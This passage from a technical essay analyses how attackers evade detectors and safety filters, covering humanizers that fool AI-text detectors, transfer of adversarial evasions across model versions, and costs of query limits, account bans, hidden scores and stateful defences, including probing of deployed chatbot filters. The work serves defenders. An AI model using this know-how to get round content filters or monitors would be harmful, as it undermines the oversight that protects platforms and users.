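Every tool altered or dropped something in at least 35% of the texts. The third column overstates the harm, because most of the quoted phrases were sample wordings or rhetorical questions, which a writer can rephrase without saying anything false. The last column is a better guide to the harm, though 19 texts are too few to rank the tools reliably. The program also makes mistakes, and a separate AI system that checked 31 of the alterations the program flagged agreed with 26.

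Tools that evaded detectors better tended to preserve fewer details, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. WriteHuman had the highest human score and damaged the most texts, while UndetectedGPT came second on evasion and did much less damage. Undetectable AI did badly at both evasion and preserving details.

Humanizers don't always damage a text heavily. Wang and colleagues also tested one that anyone can download, on US government texts full of facts. Its rewrites lost fewer than 3% of the numbers and about 1% of the names, and roughly three-quarters of them passed as human-written, averaged over four detectors. None of the four was a commercial AI-text detector, so this humanizer might do worse against Pangram or GPTZero.

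Most customers therefore need to proofread the rewritten text to evade detection without introducing errors. A student can compare the rewrite with the AI draft and correct a wrong date in a few minutes. Someone posting thousands of fake reviews can't check each one, but may not care if the details are wrong. A company publishing financial reports would care a great deal. So the share of passing texts that are useful, called u in the earlier estimate of λ, depends on the customer as well as the tool.

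Neither of the two studies, which were a year apart, checked whether the humanized text was still accurate, so some of the 96% or more that passed in 2026 may have been useless as abstracts. In one case that Karr and colleagues examined, a 129-word abstract grew to 311 words, and its average sentence length rose from 26 words to 62.

### A test that would isolate freezing

To measure the effect of freezing, researchers would run the same humanizer releases against an old detector version and its current successor, using the same source texts. With invented miss rates, the results might look like this:

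| | Old version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's humanizer | 5% | 3% |
| This year's humanizer | 60% | 20% |

Here the old version's miss rate has risen by 55 percentage points in a year, and replacing it would undo 40 points of that rise. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 studies is like having only the top left and bottom right figures, measured on different texts.

Both versions would need thresholds that flag the same share of human writing, or a stricter successor would look better than it is. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) adds that researchers should alter human texts in the same way as AI texts and report how many of them the detector flags. A detector that flagged everything a humanizer had altered would catch all the humanized AI text, but it would also flag the work of people who had used the tool to polish their own writing.

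The old version would also have to remain in public service during the test. Once a provider withdraws it, humanizer companies can no longer test against it and have no reason to. Testing a version taken out of storage would then measure its performance against tools tuned to its successor rather than to it. Outsiders can save humanizers' output, but only the provider can keep a hosted detector running.

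As with malware, telling deliberate adaptation from a general improvement in humanizers would require a detector that the sellers had never tested against. Wang and colleagues came close by asking Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, who had produced each text. The seven commercial detectors gave WriteHuman's rewrites an average human probability of 96%, but Jev gave them an 86% probability of being AI. This gap would fit a tool tuned to well-known detectors. However, Jev also classified 24% of the human-written government texts as AI, and the leaderboard had no human texts for comparison.

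No published study seems to have run the full test with humanizers. Nakajima and Mizuno came closest, but they varied the language model that wrote the text rather than a humanizer. They used 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 older scientific abstracts. They then trained some detectors once and retrained others as new models appeared, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

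A detector trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites from GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. Detectors retrained on each new model and its predecessors caught a median of 99.3%. But a detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites from Qwen3.8, a much later model.

This is drift, since OpenAI presumably did not design GPT-5 to evade a detector built for the study. The drift also came in jumps. Detectors trained on all of a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, they caught 26.6% (GPT-5) and 3.8% (Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model). These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors.

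Retraining can fail as well. Detectors trained only on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so an update that drops old training data can leave a detector unable to catch text from older models. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

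Pangram 3.3.2 also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while flagging only one of 5,000 human abstracts. For an AI-text detector, the release of a new language model can therefore matter more than the version's age. A provider that replaces its detector every January could miss most of the text from a model released in February for eleven months, even if no humanizer company ever tested against the detector.

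## Whether old evasions still work on a new version

How much a shorter service life helps depends on transfer across versions, ρ, which is the share of evasions found on one version that still work on the next. If attackers have 200 evasions of one version and 150 of them work on the next, ρ is 0.75. An attacker's only evasion still works after the change with probability ρ. If the attacker has n evasions and needs only one, the probability that at least one still works is 1 − (1 − ρ)^n, assuming each survives or fails independently of the others.

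| ρ | Chance of keeping at least one of 1 | of 10 | of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Evasions that rely on the same weakness tend to fail together, so an attacker with a large collection is less likely to have one that still works than if each failed independently. Even so, a release that breaks 95% of known evasions may barely interrupt a spammer who has a hundred of them, while stopping most people who copied one from a website.

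A new version can also let through inputs that the old one flagged. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that some updates to image classifiers made them more resistant to manipulated images overall, but also made them misclassify some images that the old version had classified correctly. An attacker who saves failed attempts and retries them on release day may therefore find an evasion even if ρ is 0.

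### Why versions share mistakes

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define transferability as the ability of an attack on one model to work against a different, possibly unknown, model. They identify two main influences on it: the target's inherent vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate, the model on which the attacker developed the attack. A vulnerable new version may therefore let through many old evasions even if it differs a lot from its predecessor.

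A common explanation for shared mistakes is that models learn them from similar data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it sort its training examples, even one unrelated to what makes an input harmful. Suppose most harmless messages in a spam filter's training data end with a postal address and most spam does not. Two filters trained on different halves of the data would both learn to treat an address as a sign that a message is harmless, and a spammer who added one could get past both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) calls useful but easily manipulated patterns "non-robust features". Because these features come from the data, models trained on separate samples from the same source are likely to learn similar ones.

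*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns that evasions exploit are useful only to models trained in the same general way. If so, evasions should transfer poorly between models trained differently, for example one that learned from labelled images and one that learned by filling in missing parts of images.

Accidental mistakes are less likely to carry over to a new version. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) notes that when developers train the same model twice on the same data, the average error rate stays about the same but the errors fall on different examples. If an attacker submitted undisguised inputs until one passed, retraining may therefore block that input, but it may still leave the new version open to inputs designed to exploit a pattern in the data.

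### Seven months of antivirus updates

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well evasions survive ordinary updates to ClamAV and ten commercial antivirus products. They worked out which parts of a malware file the verdict depended on by submitting modified versions and recording each verdict. This took an average of about 67 queries and 1.9 seconds per file. In 93% of cases, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes.

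The researchers used the results to train a separate model to predict each product's verdicts. On average, the models matched the products' verdicts on 97.4% of test files. The researchers then used the models to alter malware, and 83.8% of the altered files evaded the product they were aimed at. The products ran on the researchers' own computers with no limit on queries. At 1.9 seconds per file, testing the roughly 100,000 malware files used to train one model would take a little over two days.

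Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products three and seven months later, while the antivirus companies continued their usual updates. The copies' average agreement with these products fell from 97.53% to 96.39% after three months and 95.94% after seven. The average evasion rate fell by 7.26% over the seven months. This almost certainly means percentage points, because they calculate their other declines by subtracting one percentage from another. The seven products' evasion rates initially averaged 83.0%, so about 75.7% of the altered files still evaded detection after seven months.

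Dividing the later evasion rate by the earlier one gives a ρ of about 0.91. The true figure is lower if any product later missed files it had flagged at first. The evasion rate fell by 16.1 points for Windows Defender and 14.2 for ClamAV, which puts ρ at about 0.8 for each. For the other five products, it fell by an average of only about 4 points.

The test conditions helped the evasions survive. The researchers worked in isolated environments and did not release the altered files, so the antivirus companies had no samples to study. In a real campaign, some files would probably reach a company, which could then write a signature for them. The figures therefore measure how updates affect evasions that the companies have not seen. The products also scanned files without running them, so they could not catch malware by its behaviour. In a separate check, 44 of 48 altered files still worked,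 so a small share of the files that passed would have been useless to an attacker.

Yang and colleagues suggest that companies update signatures more often so that attackers' knowledge becomes obsolete sooner. But in their own results, seven months of regular updates removed less than a tenth of the evasions on average. More frequent updates alone are therefore unlikely to help much, because the content of an update matters more than how soon it arrives.

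### A new random seed for Gmail's file classifier

An antivirus update can leave most existing rules in place, whereas retraining a model from scratch replaces all of its parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection such retraining gives, using Magika, a Google model that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the model, and Gmail used the same parameters, so attackers had white-box access.

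Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, without breaking the files. Gmail may then send malware to a scanner for another file type. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers used this weakness to send a malicious PDF to an account they controlled, although they had to prepare it in a way that might make a real recipient less likely to open it.

They then looked for a private version that Gmail could use while the original stayed public. A provider faces a similar problem when it replaces a version that attackers know well. The simplest option is to retrain the model with a new random seed, which changes its starting values and the order of the training examples. When the researchers tried an attack built on one model against another trained with a different seed, it succeeded 35% of the time with 10 bytes changed, compared with 90% for a direct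 attack. That corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.4.

Attackers can regain most of the success they lose against a new version by training several models, each with a different random seed, and looking for changes that fool all of them. A change that works on many models probably exploits something they all learned from the data, so it is more likely to work on an unseen model. Even one additional model raised the success rate noticeably, and adding more brought it close to the rate of a direct attack.

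Other changes to the private version had similar results. The researchers varied the model's architecture and the parts of each file it read, and trained the public model to respond differently from the private one to small changes. Each measure made transfer harder at first, but an attacker who knew the general method could imitate it in their own models. When the defender kept the choice of file sections secret, attackers in the tests needed up to 4,096 models to raise their success rate above 90%.

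Adversarial training helped only against changes no larger than those the model had trained on. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model trained on 10-byte changes, and to below 90% with 15-byte changes.

The researchers' own defence scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. One round leaves enough structure for the model to learn from, while further rounds sharply reduce accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know the key can train models with other keys, but attacks using 512 such models together succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 bytes changed. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

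A provider could choose a new key for each release. Evasions of the old version should then mostly fail on the new one, since attacks transferred poorly between models with different keys, though the researchers did not test a series of releases. The key has to stay secret, and an attacker can still probe the deployed model directly. Nasr and colleagues think the method works because file types differ so much, and they caution that it could reduce accuracy far more on subtler tasks. For example, a filter that has to distinguish threats from jokes might not work well on scrambled text.

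### Training versions to differ

In an earlier project, *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024), Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues tried to plan a series of versions with few weaknesses in common. They considered a company that must replace a stolen image classifier without collecting new training data. They expected retraining with new random seeds to give too little protection, because models trained on the same data tend to reach similar solutions.

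Their method adds "hidden data" to each version's training set. An image classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before choosing a label. For each version, the researchers chose a set of features unlike those of the real training images, then adjusted computer-generated pictures until their features matched the chosen set. They gave these pictures the label they wanted to protect. Training on these pictures shifts the boundary between labels differently in each version.

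The researchers trained 50 candidates for each task and selected a series of eight. At each step they attacked the remaining candidates using the versions already chosen, and picked the candidate that resisted best. They then measured the share of attacks on one version that also worked on another, which is ρ for that pair.

| Task | Possible labels | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy with hidden data | Average ρ |
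|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 0.19 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 88.7% | 90.5% | 0.13 |
| Faces | 1,283 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 0.02 |

These values are far below those for the antivirus updates, and the method reduced accuracy little or not at all. But an attack counted as successful only if it produced a particular wrong label. If one version mistakes an altered face for a certain person and the next version mistakes it for someone else, the attack has failed to transfer by this measure. A detector has only two possible outputs, so attacks could transfer between its versions considerably more often.

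The protection also weakened as attackers collected more versions. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used all seven earlier versions together to build attacks succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding a filter that recognises attacks made from earlier versions cut this to 22.5%. The owner can build such a filter because it also has the old versions.

Frequent releases can help attackers by giving them more versions to compare. The risk is greatest for detectors that customers download, since anyone can keep every release. With a hosted detector, attackers have to build an approximate copy of each version while it is in service, and a short service life leaves them less time to do it.

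Versions that look very different can still share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers, programs that try to remove an attacker's changes from an image before it reaches a classifier. Some blur or compress the image, while others partly regenerate it with an AI model. Attacks built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers were tested with the same classifier, which may have made transfer easier. But attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones, so the shared classifier does not explain the whole result. A provider that rotates among purifiers of this kind may gain little.

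### When both sides keep retraining

So far, the attackers have mostly reused what they learned from earlier models. In *NETGUISE*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) let both the attacker and the detector retrain repeatedly. The detector belongs to a censor, who uses the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets (the small units in which networks send data) in an encrypted connection to identify which app is using it. The NetGuise program disguises a blocked app's traffic as that of a particular allowed app.

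In each of four rounds, the censor trained a new classifier on its original data plus NetGuise's latest disguised traffic. The researchers then retrained NetGuise from scratch.

| Censor's classifier | Disguises that succeeded | Change from previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | |
| After round 1 | 62.8% | −19.6 points |
| After round 2 | 52.4% | −10.4 points |
| After round 3 | 46.8% | −5.6 points |
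| After round 4 | 43.5% | −3.3 points |

Each round of retraining gained the censor a little over half as much as the one before. If the gains kept halving, the success rate would level off at about 40%. Because NetGuise produced new disguises for every classifier, these figures show how much retraining helps against an opponent who also adapts, and are not values of ρ. A less flexible rival method, which applies the same prepared changes to every connection, fared much worse. Its success rate fell from 18.4% to 8.2% after one round and 5.5% after two.

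The test favoured NetGuise by letting it examine all 30 packets before altering any of them, which is impossible on a live connection. When it had to alter each packet without seeing the next, its average success rate on the same data was 33.2%, even against a censor who never retrained. The censor also trained only on the most recent disguises, so it may have become worse at recognising older ones.

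An attacker's skill can carry over to a new version even when stored evasions do not. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to disguise Android malware by practising on one detector, then tested it on others. Across 1,764 pairings of practice and target detectors, applying the learned strategy afresh succeeded 82% more often, in relative terms, than resubmitting files that had fooled the practice detector. Part of the advantage may come from feedback, since the program can query the target as it works. Still, if a new version catches every stored file, an experienced attacker must make new queries but already knows which kinds of change tend to work.

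### Content that can be scanned again

Sometimes the attacker has to act first and cannot revise the attack later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that make small changes to photos before people post them online. The tools are meant to protect people from companies that collect photos from the web to build face recognition systems. A system trained on someone's altered photos should fail to recognise that person in ordinary ones. The tools corrupt a model's training data instead of evading a finished detector, but, as with an old evasion, the changes have to work against later models.

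Once a company has copied a photo, the photo's owner can no longer change that copy, and the company can wait for a better model. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate in the recogniser it was designed to defeat but failed against MagFace, a newer one. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model.

A company that doesn't want to wait can run the public tools on other people's photos and train its recogniser on the results. Before this training, the recogniser made errors on 55–77% of pictures of people who had used the tools, compared with 8% for people who had not. Afterwards, it recognised both groups equally well.

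Switching to a better tool did not restore the protection. When the researchers altered half of a person's photos with an early version of Fawkes and the other half with version 1.0, the recogniser that version 1.0 was designed to defeat had an error rate of only 6%. The early version had never worked against that recogniser, so half the photos were effectively unprotected.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also altered ordinary images to fool a group of leading classifiers from around 2015. The images fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. Years of changes in architecture and training methods had brought ρ close to zero, but routine retraining might not lower it that far.

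In most of the cases covered earlier, the attacker has the advantage of moving second and needs to beat only the version in service that day. A chatbot filter has to check a response before the user reads it, and antivirus software should check a program before it runs. If an evasion works, the harm may be done within seconds, and a better version released the next month cannot undo it.

A photo-sharing site or an app store keeps its content and can scan it again with each new version. An evasion then has to pass every new version to stay up. If a share ρ of evasions survives each release, a share ρ^k remains after k releases. After four releases, 66% of evasions would remain if ρ is 0.9, but under 3% if ρ is 0.4. The real share remaining would probably be higher, because evasions that survive one release are likely to be harder for the next one to catch. Attackers can replace whatever the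 site removes, but they cannot erase the evidence of what they posted.

Many uses fall between these extremes. An email service can remove a malicious attachment from an inbox, but this only protects people who have not opened it. A university that keeps essays can check them with detectors released years later, but students cannot run an essay through a better humanizer after submitting it. Rescanning can also hurt honest users, because each new scan may flag a harmless item by mistake.

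### Which changes reset the most

The changes a provider can make to a detector differ in how many existing evasions they stop and how easily attackers recover. The table lists them by how much they usually set attackers back, from least to most.

| Change | Existing evasions stopped | What attackers need in order to recover |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Those scoring between the old and new thresholds | A lower score |
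| New seed | About 60% in the Gmail study | Several models of their own |
| New data | From about 9% (antivirus updates) to nearly all (image models years apart) | Depends on what else changed |
| Targeted fix | Nearly all of the kind it targets | A variation that the fix doesn't cover |
| New kind of signal | About two-thirds in the NetGuise study, including kinds the defender had not seen | A way to fake the new signal |

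Lowering a threshold hurts attackers who stopped as soon as an input passed. Those who can see scores may already have left a margin.

The effects of new data and new seeds are hard to separate, because a provider that retrains from scratch on newer examples normally changes both. Such a release should usually stop at least as many old evasions as a new seed alone would. An update that only adds rules to an existing product can stop far fewer, as the antivirus results show. New data can also undo earlier protection. When McFadden and colleagues retrained hardened Android detectors on recent apps, the detectors regained accuracy on ordinary files but became easier to evade. A method that combined retraining with further hardening preserved both accuracy and resistance to evasion.

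Targeted fixes work very well on evasions the provider has collected, as when CAITLYN caught all 38 rewritten attacks after one update. Their effect on new evasions varies. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) simulated an antivirus company that retrained its detectors on evasions from three attack programs. One detector, a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees), then caught every evasion from all three. After the attack programs retrained against the updated detector, it caught 0.29% of new evasions from one program, 17% from another and 100% from the third.

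A fix for one kind of attack may not stop another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested this on malware detectors that receive regular updates. Training them against attacks that make tiny changes throughout a file's data did not reliably protect them against attacks that change a few parts of the program's structure, and training them against structural attacks gave no protection against the tiny changes.

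A new kind of signal ranks highest because it can expose evasions that the provider has never collected. When the censor in the NetGuise experiment looked at 100 packets instead of 30, the disguises' success rate fell from 82.4% to 26.1%, a larger drop than four rounds of retraining achieved. Accuracy on ordinary traffic did not fall, although the censor had to wait longer before deciding. But NetGuise altered only the first 30 packets, and a version that altered all 100 would probably have recovered some of the loss.

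The signal also has to be useful by itself. Wu and colleagues tested a classifier that used only the direction of each packet, which NetGuise could not change. Only 2.74% of disguises succeeded, but the classifier's score on ordinary traffic, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 97.2% to 41.5%. A provider gains most by adding a signal that is hard to fake and keeping the ones that already work.

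## Limiting what attackers learn while a version is in service

A provider can also leave a version in place and make probing slower or riskier. In the estimate λ ≈ rQ, r is the chance that one try succeeds and Q is the number of tries a day. Query limits and account bans reduce Q. Other measures reduce what attackers learn from each try. This hinders attackers who use each result to choose the next input.

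### Query limits

Suppose one try in 10,000 succeeds, and an attacker has ten accounts that each make 100 tries a day. Q is then 1,000 tries a day, λ is 0.1 successes a day, and the first success takes about 10 days on average. Cutting the limit to 10 tries a day per account raises that average to about 100 days.

| Tries allowed per account per day | Total tries per day | Average wait | Evaded by day 30 | Evaded by day 182 |
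|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 days | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 days | 26% | 84% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 days | 3% | 17% |

These figures are for an attacker who tries inputs blindly. The most efficient attack in Debenedetti and colleagues' image tests, a guided search, needed a median of 328 queries, which would take just over three days at 100 tries a day.

Strict limits also shut out honest users. The forum in the earlier example receives 1,000 messages a day, so a daily limit of 100 would leave nine in ten unchecked. A provider can give higher limits to customers who prove who they are, but this burdens small sites and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

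Attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for passing the text-message check that many platforms require at sign-up. Over the year to July 2025, passing cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. To undo the cut from 100 tries to 10, an attacker needs 90 more accounts, which would cost about $23 at the US price and $444 at the Japanese price. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

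### Account bans

Banning accounts for flagged queries makes failed attempts cost attackers money, because they have to buy new accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested two versions of an attack on a commercial detector of sexual images. The detector flagged 172 of the ordinary version's 225 queries and 79 of the careful version's 311. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta does, the ordinary version would use up about 25 accounts and the careful version about 12. At the average American price for an account, those would cost about $6.50 and $3.

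Bans therefore deter attackers mainly where accounts are hard to replace. A student has only one university account, and a company that loses a paid account may have trouble opening another under the same name. The UK AI Security Institute's automated probing of deployed chatbot filters took hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts exempt from bans. An attacker without that exemption might have needed a great many accounts.

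A detector's false positives harm honest users. If it flags 1% of harmless messages and violations never expire, someone who posts 20 messages a day will reach seven violations in about five weeks. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% of those appealed (Anthropic, 2025). A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, cites the company's figures for the second half of 2025: 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. It adds that a whole company can lose access at once.

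Anthropic overturned only about one in 700 or 800 bans, but the true share of mistakes could be higher because some people never appeal. The figures also cover every kind of violation, so they do not measure how accurately Anthropic identifies probing.

### Hidden scores

An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.83 to 0.81 knows that the last change to the input helped. If the detector reports only that it flagged both versions of the input, the attacker can't tell whether the change helped.

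Tests by Feng suggest how much withholding scores can matter. Against Blacklight, the defence that compares queries with one another, an attack that used scores succeeded on 100% of large photographs and took about 10,600 queries. Two attacks that saw only the final label succeeded on 50%, and took about 27,600 and 37,900 queries when they succeeded. On small pictures, however, all three needed between 1,300 and 1,600 queries. The attacks also measured changes to an image differently, so the missing scores may not explain the whole gap.

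Without scores, OpenAI's moderation customers couldn't set their own thresholds, and sites that want to send borderline posts to a human reviewer would have difficulty identifying them. Coarser scores are a compromise. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector that rates images from 1 to 5, using only whether the rating was at least 4. The attack still succeeded, although the changes to the images were noticeable.

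Few services can hide the verdict itself. If a post appears on the site, it passed, and an attacker can check this from a second account.

### Delayed answers

Delay works best against a search in which each query depends on the previous answer. If every answer takes an hour, a search of 328 such queries takes about two weeks, instead of an hour and a half at 5,000 queries a day. Delay barely slows blind attackers, because they can submit thousands of candidates together and get all the results an hour later. A guided attacker can also run many searches at once, which may produce a large stock of evasions, although each search still takes two weeks.

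A chatbot filter can't delay its verdicts because it has to answer within moments. A conference that screens papers, or an app store that reviews new software, can hold its verdicts for days with little harm to honest users. A social network could publish posts at once and remove bad ones later, but then every unwanted post would stay up during the delay.

### Watching for similar queries

Stateful defences compare each query with earlier ones and refuse to answer or ban the account when two are too similar. This keeps attackers from guiding their search by comparing the detector's responses to slightly different inputs, but it doesn't stop an input that passes on the first try.

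An early version of this defence kept a separate history for each account and banned any account that sent similar queries. Feng found that attackers could complete their attacks using fewer than 25 accounts, and the two quickest attacks needed only two or three.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that compares all users' queries to catch attackers who use many accounts. It converts each image into a small set of codes that stay mostly the same when the image changes slightly. In the paper's tests, it detected most attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands. When it refused every query it recognised as part of an attack, no attack succeeded. PIHA, a similar defence from 2023, summarises images differently. In Feng's tests, no ordinary attack succeeded against PIHA more than 39% of the time, and most of these attacks never succeeded.

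Against each defence, on each image collection, at least one of Feng's adaptive attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The defences still slowed attackers down a little. On small images, one attack needed about 900 queries with no defence and about 1,500 with Blacklight. At 5,000 queries a day, that is seven hours instead of four. At commercial image services' prices, the extra queries cost between $1 and $18.

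When Feng tightened Blacklight's similarity threshold, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the share of honest queries refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million honest queries a day, that would mean 9,000 wrongful refusals instead of 2,000. The proof by Hooda and colleagues shows that the trade-off between catching attacks and refusing honest queries gets worse the more an attacker's queries differ from one another.

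Most of this research concerns images, but Feng also ran a small test on text. Blacklight cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack raised it back to 78%. The adapted attack changed about a fifth of the words, which could ruin a message whose exact wording matters.

Stateful defences have worked somewhat better for malware detectors. In tests reported in *MalProtect* (2023), attacks succeeded at least 60% of the time in most cases against earlier stateful defences, but at most about 18% of the time against MalProtect, a new defence that looks for more than similarity between queries.

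### Newer defences and their memory

Three later defences, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, reportedly cut the success rate of the attack that had beaten Blacklight to 0%. In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three with other attacks in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The table gives the success rate of the best attack on each defence. In repeated runs, the attacker starts again from a different random point and works only on images for which the attack has not yet succeeded.

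| Defence | One run | Repeated runs | More runs, with larger changes to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | over 99% | not tested | not tested |
| QPA | 59.5% | 67.5% (5 runs) | 96.0% (15 runs) |
| AdvQDet | 21.0% | 39.0% (10 runs) | 75.5% (22 runs) |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured changes to an image. One standard attack succeeded against QPA only 1% of the time under the measure its designers had mostly used, but 32.5% of the time under another common measure. Ali and colleagues also let the attacker see scores and left attacks without scores for later work. AdvQDet resisted attacks best, and adding random cropping to it cut the attacker's final success rate from 75.5% to 49%.

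Repeated runs matter because a defence cannot store queries forever. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the history every day or two. Blacklight's designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack, and QPA's designers estimated an average wait of 333 days. If that first estimate was right, Blacklight could have protected a detector for longer than the 641 days that text-moderation-007 was in service. But an attacker who made one run after each daily reset would finish the 15 runs against QPA in about two weeks.

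Flagging similar queries can seriously harm honest users whose inputs naturally look alike. When Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on photographs of German traffic signs, 73% to 99.5% of photos of the 80 km/h sign set off a false alarm, depending on the threshold, because they resembled photos of other signs. AdvQDet answers a suspicious query by repeating its answer to the earlier image that the query resembles, so an honest user could receive the label for the wrong sign.

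### Defences that adapt as well

*The Adaptive Arms Race* describes a defence that learns by trial and error when to mislead an attacker. The defence answers a suspicious query with the model's second choice of label instead of refusing it, so the attacker gets no clear sign that the query triggered the defence. The researchers trained attacks and defences against each other on two collections of small images.

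Their adaptive attacks succeeded against Blacklight 78–98% of the time on the harder collection. Attacks that kept learning succeeded against the adaptive defence 1–36% of the time across both collections, even in the results least favourable to the defence. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. The researchers conclude that defences which respond to probing are necessary but not sufficient, because attackers eventually get past any such defence that stays fixed.

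The experiment allowed only one attack at a time, and in the main tests about half of all queries came from the attacker. A public service would have to find a few attackers among millions of honest users. Misleading answers are also riskier for a detector than for an image classifier with ten labels. A detector has only two answers, so giving a misleading answer about an input it would normally flag means letting that input through. It can safely mislead attackers only by flagging inputs that would have passed, which produces false positives for any honest users it mistakes for attackers.

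### When the attacker has a copy

All these measures depend on the provider seeing the attacker's queries. They do nothing against someone who searches for evasions offline, using an installed antivirus product or a model's published weights, or who tests files on a private service such as AVCheck.

Hosting a detector keeps attackers from getting a copy, but they can still train a substitute on its outputs, as Yang and colleagues did with antivirus products. Li and colleagues considered this a minor threat in 2020, because such attacks had low success rates and defences against them existed. The high evasion rates in the antivirus study give more reason for concern.

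Query limits can make a substitute slower to build. Yang and colleagues needed about 6.7 million queries per product, which they could make quickly on their own computers. At 5,000 queries a day, one account on a hosted service would need more than three and a half years, but 100 accounts would need only about two weeks. Banning accounts can also help, because attackers need examples of flagged inputs to train a substitute, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out. Hooda and colleagues cite a stateful defence called SEAT that forced attackers to use up to 65 accounts to copy one model. Verifying 65 accounts at the average American price would cost about $17.

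Once attackers have a good substitute for a detector version, the substitute stays accurate for as long as that version doesn't change. Attackers can also save every answer they receive, so limits on queries protect a version less as it ages.

### Free public endpoints

A free endpoint is a public address where anyone can send inputs to a detector without paying. Small forums, researchers and volunteer projects rely on free endpoints, and many could not build their own detector. But attackers can also use these endpoints to probe the detector.

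Charging for queries would deter some attackers. The image services that Feng considered typically charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. If one try in 10,000 succeeds, a blind attacker would pay an average of $10 to $15 for the first evasion, too little to matter to a serious criminal. If one in a million succeeds, the average rises to between $1,000 and $1,500. But at the same prices, a forum that checks 1,000 messages a day would pay roughly $365 to $550 a year, which might be enough to make a volunteer-run site stop checking.

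A moderation service can rarely ban anyone just for sending harmful text, but the sites that call it can combine its public verdict with information that attackers can't test at the endpoint, such as the age of an account or how many people have reported it. A site can also keep its own threshold secret, although attackers who see the public scores can aim for a very low score to be safe.

### When limits can justify a longer service life

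To keep the chance of any evasion below 10% over 641 days, a provider would have to limit all attackers combined to fewer than two tries a day if one try in 10,000 succeeds, or to about 160 a day if one in a million does.

A face recognition system at a guarded door can meet the stricter target because each failed try risks an arrest. A hosted filter might meet the looser one if customers have verified accounts they would not want to lose, the filter reveals only its verdict, and testers under the same restrictions as customers rarely succeed. In those cases, limits can justify keeping a version in service longer, as long as the provider watches for signs that someone has built a substitute.

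A free service that allows each anonymous account 5,000 queries a day exceeds both targets as soon as one determined attacker uses it. Query limits on such a service may delay the first evasion by days or weeks, which gives the provider time to prepare a successor but does not justify keeping the old version for another year. Limits do not justify any extension for installed software or published weights, because the provider cannot control how often attackers test their attempts.

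## What customers lose when a detector version changes

Many customers want old versions to stay in service for reasons unrelated to attackers. A company that adopts a detector sets thresholds for it, schedules staff to review the posts it flags, writes code that reads its categories, and sometimes has it formally approved. A new version can disrupt any of these arrangements.

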